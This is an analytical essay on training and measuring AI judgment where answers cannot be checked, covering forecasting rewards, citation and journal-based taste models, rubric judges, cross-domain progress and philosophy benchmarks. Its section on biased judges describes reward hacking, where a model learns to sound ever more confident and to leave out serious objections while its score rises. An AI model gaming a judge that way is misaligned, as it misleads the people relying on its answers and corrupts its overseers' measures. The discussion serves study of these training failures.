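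The researchers also had to change the reward. Under their version of the Brier score, a model that gives an answer with a 5% chance of being right, and states that probability, earns an average of 0.0025. Declining to guess earns 0, so the model has little incentive to guess. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for each correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it gives the model no incentive to overstate its confidence.

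The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has eight billion parameters but got a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion. It also became better calibrated on factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting, so part of what it learned transferred. However, a change of question format blocked transfer even within forecasting. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and the researchers had to add 2,000 of those to the training.

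Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the startup Mantic trained a stronger model on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 0, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. That is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69% on a typical question. Further training brought no improvement. In this experiment, giving the model good information helped more than training its judgment. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points from training and never reached the score that the untrained model had with them.

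Mantic's system finished its research before training began, so the model could not learn from the reward what to look for. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search during training. The model learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per forecast instead of 3.8, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is negligible, and always answering 50% would score 0.25 on an ordinary Brier scale, where lower is better. The questions may have been unusually hard, but the result is better evidence that training can make a small model match an expensive one than that either model forecasts well.

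With all these methods, the outcome doesn't show which step of the research or reasoning was good. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewards based on outcomes may teach a model merely to state how often similar events usually happen. Mantic's model learned more than that, since always answering 18.8%, the rate of "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored only 22.3. All of these projects avoided most of the wait for outcomes by using past questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that forecasts open questions and adds each reward when the event resolves. This prevents answers from leaking, but training has to wait for the events again.

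### Rewards from citations and journal decisions

No later event settles how important a paper was, so researchers have used citations as a proxy. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They trained a model by rewarding it for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Its accuracy on 1,000 new pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

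The model had to pick the correct paper in both orders to get credit, so a coin flip would score 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score 0%. One small model went from 5% to 62%, partly because it learned to ignore the order. The larger model's gains on tasks it wasn't trained on are stronger evidence of a real skill. A copy trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, and the version trained on all fields became better at predicting peer reviewers' scores. The model may have learned what makes research valuable, or which topics and styles appeal to reviewers and attract citations.

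Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose research. The model wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. Three leading AI models preferred the new ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. But training with an untrained judge produced a win rate of 73.0%, so citations contributed only a small part of the improvement. No human rated the ideas or carried them out, and other AI ideas have lost their apparent advantage once researchers tried them.

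Citations also arrive years after a researcher has to choose a project. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' publication decisions instead of citations. They reduced each published article to a short pitch, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. They then trained models by imitation, on pitches paired with the correct answers, to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article.

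In management, a small model trained on 4,479 pitches got 59.2% of 120 new ones right, compared with 25% for guessing. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding 31 pitches on which the vote tied. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%.

That last figure understates how well the general models could judge pitches. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the one from the higher tier 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 76% of the time without special training and 84% with it. The general models could usually rank ideas but didn't apply the field's cutoffs between tiers, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Much of the advantage from training may therefore come from learning a profession's grading standards.

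Those standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent pitches, while one trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The standards did not carry over well to other fields either. A GPT-4.1 model trained on management scored 55.0% in that field but averaged 37.9% in the other seven social sciences. A researcher who wants to publish in a particular journal could use such a model, but it may reject an unconventional idea for the same reasons editors do.

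Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached only 40.3% on the management pitches, well below imitation. The judge of Reddit stories also did worse when it explained its judgment first. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning may therefore be a poor way to train taste, even though it produced the largest gains in mathematics.

### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

When there is neither an outcome nor a record of past decisions, developers can write down what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight and is labelled essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. A rubric might give 5 points for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for explaining the evidence and 1 for being brief. An answer with the right diagnosis and a sound but long explanation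 would earn 8 of the 9 points, whereas checking only the diagnosis would give it the same score as a lucky guess.

Rubrics are useful even where answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which rubrics penalised unsound steps in mathematical solutions that happened to reach the right answer. It also cites a study in which combining rubrics with answer checking worked better than either alone. But in *Rubrics as Rewards*, much of the knowledge needed for the rubric comes from the reference answer. Where experts disagree about the answer, they will also disagree about what belongs in the rubric.

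*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a method for training creative writing with a model judge. The judge compares two texts, writes a critique based on its own principles and gives each text a score from 0 to 10. The paper calls the results "reliable verifiable rewards", but expressing the judge's opinion as a number doesn't make it verifiable. The experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that such rewards can greatly improve the qualities that judges like, but whether those qualities make writing good depends on the judge.

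### Why more data cures noise but not bias

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability *p* and makes its mistakes at random. If each correct pick scores +1 and each wrong pick scores −1, a perfect judge averages 1 and this one averages 2*p* − 1. The useful signal shrinks by that factor, while the random variation between comparisons stays about the same. Averaging reduces random variation only by the square root of the number of comparisons, so training needs about 1/(2*p* − 1)² times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect judge.

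| Judge picks the better answer | Remaining signal | Comparisons needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.80 | 1.6 times as many |
| 77% | 0.54 | 3.4 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 53% | 0.06 | 278 times |

Experienced researchers agreed with one another on the safety research proposals 77% of the time, and the best model agreed with them 60% of the time. If these were accuracy rates, the model would need to make about seven times as many comparisons as the researchers to provide the same information. AI judgments are so much cheaper than human ones that using the model would often still cost less. Random error makes training more expensive, but the better answer still gets the higher average reward.

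This calculation fails when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the better of two arguments also sounds more confident in 80% of pairs, and a judge always picks the more confident one. The judge is right 80% of the time, so by the formula, fewer than three times as many comparisons should make up for the errors. But with more comparisons, the model would only learn more precisely that the more confident argument wins. Adding judges with the same preference would not help.

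In Gong and colleagues' human ratings, a larger panel added little. Junior researchers gave an average of 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote was right 40.8% of the time. Editors and board members gave about three ratings per pitch and reached 41.6%, and smaller random panels of junior researchers did about as well. If the raters' errors had been independent, a panel seven times as large should have done noticeably better. Averaging the ratings of leading AI models would have a similar problem, since six of the eleven never used the lowest tier.

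Training on a biased judge also makes the judge less accurate. For example, a model writes several versions of an argument, the judge prefers the ones that sound more confident, and training makes that tone more common. The arguments may also improve at first, because confidence and quality usually go together. Eventually every argument sounds confident, and the judge can no longer tell good ones from bad ones. The model can then raise its score only by sounding still more confident, even if that means leaving out a serious objection, so its score keeps rising while the arguments get worse.

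This is one form of reward hacking. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model slows it but doesn't correct the judge. Developers can also collect fresh human ratings of the newest answers, or test the model with a judge that wasn't used in training. Yin and colleagues tested their models with a second judge. Their original test judge preferred the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval answers 61.2% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 29.9%, while the second judge preferred them 21.9% and 8.9% of the time. The chat-trained model's odds of being preferred were 3.7 times the mathematics-trained model's with the first judge and 2.9 times with the second, so most of its advantage remained. But this test wouldn't reveal a preference that both judges share, such as one for confident answers.

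### Signals that philosophy could supply

Journal decisions are the easiest training signal to collect in philosophy. Gong and colleagues needed only about 2,000 to 5,600 examples per field, and training one of their models cost around $10 per field. A similar model for philosophy could learn what referees regard as original or careful, and it might help an editor sort submissions. But it would also learn the profession's fashions. If most philosophers in a tradition share a mistaken assumption, decades of their journals would contain thousands of examples that train the model to favor it.

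Rubrics could cover some philosophical skills without settling philosophical disputes. A judge could check whether an essay contradicts itself, describes an opponent's view fairly, states the premises it needs and answers the obvious objection. Assigning weights is difficult because how far a theory's simplicity can make up for an implausible consequence is itself a philosophical question, and a developer who gives simplicity three points and plausibility five has taken a position on it.

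Training on resolved forecasts can help with philosophical questions only indirectly. OpenForecaster's better calibration carried over to factual questions, so similar training might also make a model less overconfident about ethics or consciousness. But nobody could check this by counting how many of the claims it gave a 70% probability were true, because philosophers don't agree on which claims are true.

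For the same reason, nobody can calculate how many comparisons a philosophical judge would need. The formula requires the chance that the judge is right, and philosophers can measure only how often judges agree. A developer could partly solve this by taking arguments that experts consider sound, inserting a known flaw into half of them, such as a word that changes meaning between two premises, and rewarding the model for finding it. This would make part of philosophy checkable and let developers measure how often judges are wrong. It would work best for faulty steps in reasoning, since a developer can't plant a false premise without already knowing which premises are false.

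## Progress compared across checkable and judgment-heavy domains

Training experiments show what feedback can do for one model, but we need to compare successive models to see whether judgment is falling behind. To tell whether the gap is widening or judgment is following at a steady delay, we need dates for progress in both checkable and judgment-heavy domains, and a common scale, which is harder to find.

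### Mathematics and software

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, although olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Within about a year, models were also solving research problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

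*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports both the failures and the successes of one large release. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63% (about 6% of all the problems it was given) and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not just produce the kind of answer that is easiest to check.

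A 6% success rate is very useful in mathematics because referees and proof checkers can pick out the correct proofs. A chief executive with 4,000 merger proposals, 6% of them good, would have no such way to find the good ones. Easy checking therefore helps AI both in training and when people select from its output. It also distorts comparisons between domains, because a count of solved problems reflects the best of many attempts, while blind readings and expert panels usually score a typical attempt.

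The best-known measure of AI progress in software is the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates each task by how long a human professional needs for it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

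The individual figures are rough. The 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Success half the time is also a low standard for many jobs. When METR required 80% reliability, GPT-5's horizon fell to 25 minutes.

Models can manage much longer tasks when the instructions are exact. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation. It can compare its version with a working copy any number of times, but it can't see the original code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on an Epoch AI podcast that models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. The comparisons give the model feedback throughout the task on how much work remains.

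### Uneven progress among checkable fields

Public records of discoveries show that fast checking doesn't guarantee fast progress. Disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose steeply in 2026. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. Over the first half of 2026, the number of all disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45%, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. AI may be better at finding flaws than at finding the ones that matter, but the gap may also reflect a delay, since attackers often take months to use a new flaw.

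Records for faster algorithms showed no clear acceleration by August 2026, although a computer can measure speed almost instantly. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining around 50 rating points a year. One possible reason is that people spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to find better chess programs. Another is that AI companies keep some of their best algorithms secret.

A third record from that time has since shown that a long period of slow progress can end suddenly. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n* to the power ω operations, and mathematicians have tried since the 1960s to find the lowest possible ω. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the record by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that achieves 2.25, lowering the record about fifty times as far as those six improvements combined. *Matrix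 Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November the company released an AI-generated proof that ω cannot be any lower. Scores on a judgment benchmark could rise just as suddenly after a year of little progress.

### Comparisons on one scale

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in time horizons outside software, but at very different levels. In 2025 the horizons for contest mathematics, science questions and software were roughly similar, while the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes one test of this skill in which people took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded on 73% of tasks. The best AI systems at the time succeeded on a little over 40%.

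Researchers can check the answers to all these tasks, so a lack of checking can't explain the hundredfold difference. The comparison also leaves out judgment-heavy tasks, whose length is a poor guide to their difficulty. A forecaster can spend an hour or a month on the same question, and a poem that took a week to write isn't necessarily harder to match than one that took an afternoon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update included open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.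 The first result needs a human comparison, since experienced researchers probably also have many ideas for tests that their colleagues would reject. Neither result can show a trend until METR repeats the tasks with later models.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) puts a wider range of work on one scale. It scores 134 long tasks from 0 to 100, including 13 in formal mathematics and 19 in professional fields such as finance and law, many of which it marks with rubrics. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, with feedback along the way. Their average score followed this formula closely:

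*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the score the model would eventually approach, *t*mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If *S*max is 80, *t*mid is 4 hours and β is 1, a model scores 40 after 4 hours and 60 after 12.

The same formula fitted formal mathematics and professional work, which suggests that models can use feedback from a rubric much as they use feedback from a proof checker. However, ByteDance fitted the formula's three numbers separately for each field, so professional work could have a lower ceiling or a slower rise and still match the formula. Across all tasks combined, the speed of learning doubled about every three months, but an average dominated by science and engineering could hide slower progress in professional work. Most real strategic decisions also have no rubric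 to consult every few hours.

### One general ability?

If a single general ability explained most differences between models, models that were better at mathematics would normally have better judgment too. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. He found a strong general component, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Models that scored high on a second, smaller component were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, as is typical of Anthropic's Claude.

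The benchmarks in such analyses mostly have answer keys, so the general component may describe only checkable tasks. Progress over time can also produce a correlation without any shared ability. Suppose mathematics training raises mathematics scores by 10 points a year, and separate writing training raises writing scores by 5. Across models from five successive years, the two scores would be perfectly correlated even if neither kind of training helped the other.

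Comparing models from about the same time avoids much of this problem. Four models whose TasteVal scores differed nearly threefold all scored near chance on TASTE. Four models and 92 pairs of proposals are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a general ability strong enough to cover both skills should have had some visible effect on the results.

Mathematics itself has a similar divide. Burnham said on the Epoch AI podcast that AI was not very good at finding suitable problems for the organisation's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. The problems have to be interesting, and a program has to be able to check the solutions. People supplied most of the ideas, and some of them used AI to help write the checking programs.

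### The o1 chart and later models

OpenAI published early evidence of uneven progress in September 2024, when it introduced o1-preview, its first public model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. People compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and the older GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for personal writing.

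The chart compares one AI model with another, so it can't show that o1-preview wrote worse than people, but it suggests that the new training had done little for writing, at least in the form OpenAI used then. DeepSeek's R1 did better a few months later, after the company added rewards for open-ended answers. In the last stage of training, R1's score on AlpacaEval, the test of conversation, rose by about 25 percentage points, while its score on the AIME mathematics contest barely changed. This fits the training experiments on small models.

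Two years after the chart, some gap remains. Faisal reports that OpenAI's data from November 2026 also show models falling short on work that requires judgment, though the models are now compared with people instead of an older model.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor and colleagues base much of their claim of a "growing chasm" on an experiment by their own research group. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

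The agents did all the engineering without help and suggested directions much like those the human authors had taken. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. So the models could often recognise that a paper was weak but couldn't work out how to improve it.

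Some of these failures have little to do with a lack of checkable answers. The agents ignored the paper's strict length limits, which a program can check. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the software around the first model is less likely to be the cause. But two papers from one summer can show only that a gap exists, not whether it is growing, and the group has not yet repeated the test with later models.

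Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, reached a nearly opposite conclusion the same month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful mathematical questions, but replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability.

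Patel argues that AI can get better at judgment even if skill at mathematics doesn't transfer to it directly. Much of AI research has quick measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If AI becomes very good at this research, it will find better ways to train models, and those models will be better at everything. Patel cites METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is.

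One critic objected that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several such measures, including how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and adds that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it later worked for writing and images too.

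This history is good evidence that research on a narrow task can improve many abilities, but weaker evidence that it will close the gap between them. According to Patel, GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything and can solve Millennium problems, but it still can't do a video editor's job. A better learning method also still depends on the feedback available. It could train a skilled forecaster with fewer resolved questions, but where the only feedback is raters' opinions, it might just learn the raters' biases faster.

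Part of the disagreement comes from conflating the gap between AI's mathematical ability and its judgment with the gap between its judgment and people's. Since GPT-4, AI forecasters have caught up with superforecasters, but AI's mathematics has advanced even further. AI's judgment may therefore be catching up with people's while falling further behind its own mathematics. The first gap should worry people who want AI to check its own technical plans, while the second matters to someone choosing between a human adviser and an AI one.

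### When AI reached human level

Most dates in the table are when researchers reported a result, so the ability may be older.

| Task | AI passed ordinary people | AI matched experts | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | By January 2025, on school contest problems | July 2025 for top school students; 2026 for many open research problems | Answer keys and proofs |
| Software | No useful comparison, since most people can't program | By November 2026, on half of tasks lasting about a work week | Mostly automatic tests |
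| Forecasting | Between October 2024 and October 2025 | Summer 2026, on questions resolved within months | Events |
| Short literary passages | By 2024, with general readers as judges | 2025, with trained writers as judges and a specially trained model | Readers' choices |
| Writing business plans | 2024, against startup applicants | Not shown | Investors' ratings |
| Predicting which projects raise money | 2026, against managers from a survey site | Not shown, since only three investors took part | Money raised |
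| Running AI experiments | Not tested | 2026 | Measured scores |
| Choosing research proposals | Not tested | Not by August 2026 | Researchers' opinions |
| Producing a whole research paper | Not tested | Not by August 2026 | The original authors' reviews |

The columns mean different things in different rows. METR's human standard for software is closer to a new employee or outside contractor than to someone who knows the project well. In the literary studies, accomplished writers produced the human texts in both columns, but the judges differed.

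Some of the apparent lag in judgment-heavy domains such as literature may also come from slower testing. Developers can run a mathematics benchmark on the day they release a model, but a blind test of fiction requires recruiting writers and readers. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the study in which trained writers preferred prose from a fine-tuned version of it appeared more than a year later.

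### Turning a gap into months

We estimate how many months AI is behind by dividing the gap by the speed of progress. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.020 worse than superforecasters, and the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year, which put AI about 15 months behind. The same model was already ahead of the public. The gap to superforecasters then closed in about nine months, partly because specialised systems improved faster than the general models used in the estimate.

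A comparison with mathematics depends even more on which people AI is compared with. Forecasting was about a year behind mathematics if matching superforecasters is equivalent to winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, but there is no basis for equating the two. Forecasting also has no equivalent of proving the Riemann hypothesis, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be.

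The assumed doubling time can change the estimated lag as much as the choice of people does. A horizon 100 times shorter is between six and seven doublings behind. That is a lag of nearly four years if horizons double every seven months, but two years if they double every 3.6 months.

Converting leads to months of progress can also show that measures that look very different agree. On the eight AI research tasks, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, but its final score was only 14% higher. At the recent pace, the efficiency lead takes 3.6 months to build up. Final scores improve much more slowly, so the score lead takes about 2.8 months. By either measure, the model was roughly three months past the experts.

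There is no similar calculation for fiction. It would require dividing the gap by a rate of progress, and the blind tests don't provide one because they used different texts, judges and instructions.

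## Direct tests of philosophical and conceptual reasoning

Philosophy has no proof checker and no resolved forecasts, so a direct test has to score something other than the truth of a model's conclusions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one. They call a question *conceptual* if nobody has a realistic way to find the answer or an accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Examples are whether humans have free will and what makes a voting rule fair. Whether a given list of voting rules is contradictory is not a conceptual question, because a proof can settle it.

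Their method assumes that people agree about arguments more readily than about conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. But its supporters and critics can both accept that cases where killing one person to save five seems wrong are a serious objection to it. They can also agree that puzzles about infinite amounts of well-being are nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

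### Scoring an objection

The dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them. It began with 951 critiques and had 1,461 by August 2026. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Two of the scales measure how central the attacked claim is to the position and how strongly the critique refutes that claim. Multiplying these two scores gives the damage to the position, so a critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends does 0.25 damage. The other five scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue and overall quality.

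One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, its second is that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise implies an "ought", because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

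Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. This item tests careful logic more than knowledge. Knowledge may even have made the model's answer worse, since it described the supposed error as a well-known fallacy.

Other items depend on judgment. In one, the position is that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only other people's actions can. According to the critique, this oddly implies that a person whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but a person born without legs is not. Four raters scored the strength of this critique at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. They all understood the argument but differed in how convincing they found the comparison.

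### How far raters and models agree

Six people gave the first ratings, but one of them, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. To check how much the ratings depended on her opinion, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They could change a score because of an argument, but not merely because the others disagreed.

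Cooper and colleagues measure error as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores. Before the discussion, individual raters differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model they tested, differed by 0.169. The average includes each person's own final scores, which reduces the human errors by up to a quarter. Correcting for that would still leave the human errors well below GPT-5's.

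These raters agreed much more closely than the researchers who rated safety proposals for TASTE. Most of their large disagreements came from reading a text differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. A large disagreement remained in three cases, including the comparison of the two people without legs. Raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea of scoring arguments instead of conclusions.

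Part of GPT-5's error may come from how it used the scale. The average critique scored a little over 0.3, so a model that scores most critiques around 0.6 will have a large error even if it ranks them all correctly. A second measure avoids this by comparing critiques of the same position. A model is penalized only for ranking a pair in the wrong order, and the penalty is larger when Cooper saw a larger difference between the two. Random guessing has an average loss of 0.173. GPT-4's loss was 0.152, which is 12% lower than guessing, and GPT-5's was 0.080, which is 54% lower.

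However, a model could do well partly by recognising who wrote a critique, since most critiques by AI models are weak and nearly all the long ones by the researchers are strong. This exaggerates the models' ability. The researchers also made the test harder for AI by adding critiques that the best AI judges disagreed about or had wrongly praised, which understates the models' ability. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

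Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. But models without the extra thinking could still explain themselves step by step, as Opus 4 did about Aunt Dahlia, so the test compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5, o3-pro and o3, all trained to reason at length, took three of the top four places. Training on checkable problems may therefore have helped with philosophy, even though reasoning for longer didn't.

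METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks for evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, so it was treating judging arguments as part of research ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that outside testing was consistent with this. That conclusion is about research as a whole, so it is weak evidence about how well the model judges arguments. Newsroom America's summary of METR's broader update two months later reports that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

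### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that combines LMCA, which makes up 60% of the score, with two other tests that make up 20% each. Redwood Research built the index in collaboration with Anthropic.

One of them, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, researchers ask a model for the probability that a claim A is true, and separately ask another copy for the probability that A and a second claim B are both true. If the answers are 40% and 50%, at least one must be wrong, whatever A and B are. The score uses 567 such constraints that people have checked. A program can mark this test of logical care, but a model can pass it and still be wrong, for example by consistently applying a mistaken theory of consciousness.

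The last test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. All of them have objectively correct answers.

Random guessing would score 0 on the index. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The other two tests have a maximum of about 100, so the highest realistic score on the index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1.

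The decision theory questions were nearly solved by then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly, which is about 97 on the index's scale after adjusting for the 40% that guessing gets right. If Opus 5 did equally well, it earned about 19 of its points on these questions and about 54 of the 71 realistically available from the other two tests. Most of its remaining weakness would then be in judging arguments and staying consistent.

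The index also ranks models differently from other tests. Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on the index, but Fable 5 does better on many outside benchmarks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Fable 5 was also the only model to beat chance on TASTE. Recognising a flawed argument and recognising a promising research project may be fairly separate skills.

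### Newcomb-like problems

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action can cause. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more, and the theory recommends taking both.

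In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about decision problems like Newcomb's. They distinguished *capability questions*, which have an agreed answer, from *attitude questions*, on which decision theorists differ. DTBench makes the same distinction and, according to Epoch AI, has 130 attitude questions that don't count towards the score, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

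A capability question could ask how accurate the predictor must be before evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. If its accuracy is *p*, the theory favors one box when *p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so *p* must be above 50.05%. Supporters of both theories would accept this answer. Such a question tests knowledge of the theories and care in applying them, but not the judgment needed to choose between them. Fable 5's 98% therefore shows that AI can reason almost faultlessly within a decision theory, at least when the possible answers are listed.

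*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the leading models agree on taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers are divided, and in a 2020 survey the largest group, about 39%, favoured taking both. The essay offers several possible explanations. Human raters may have rewarded one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, favouring one box may help models answer other questions, or one-boxing may be correct.

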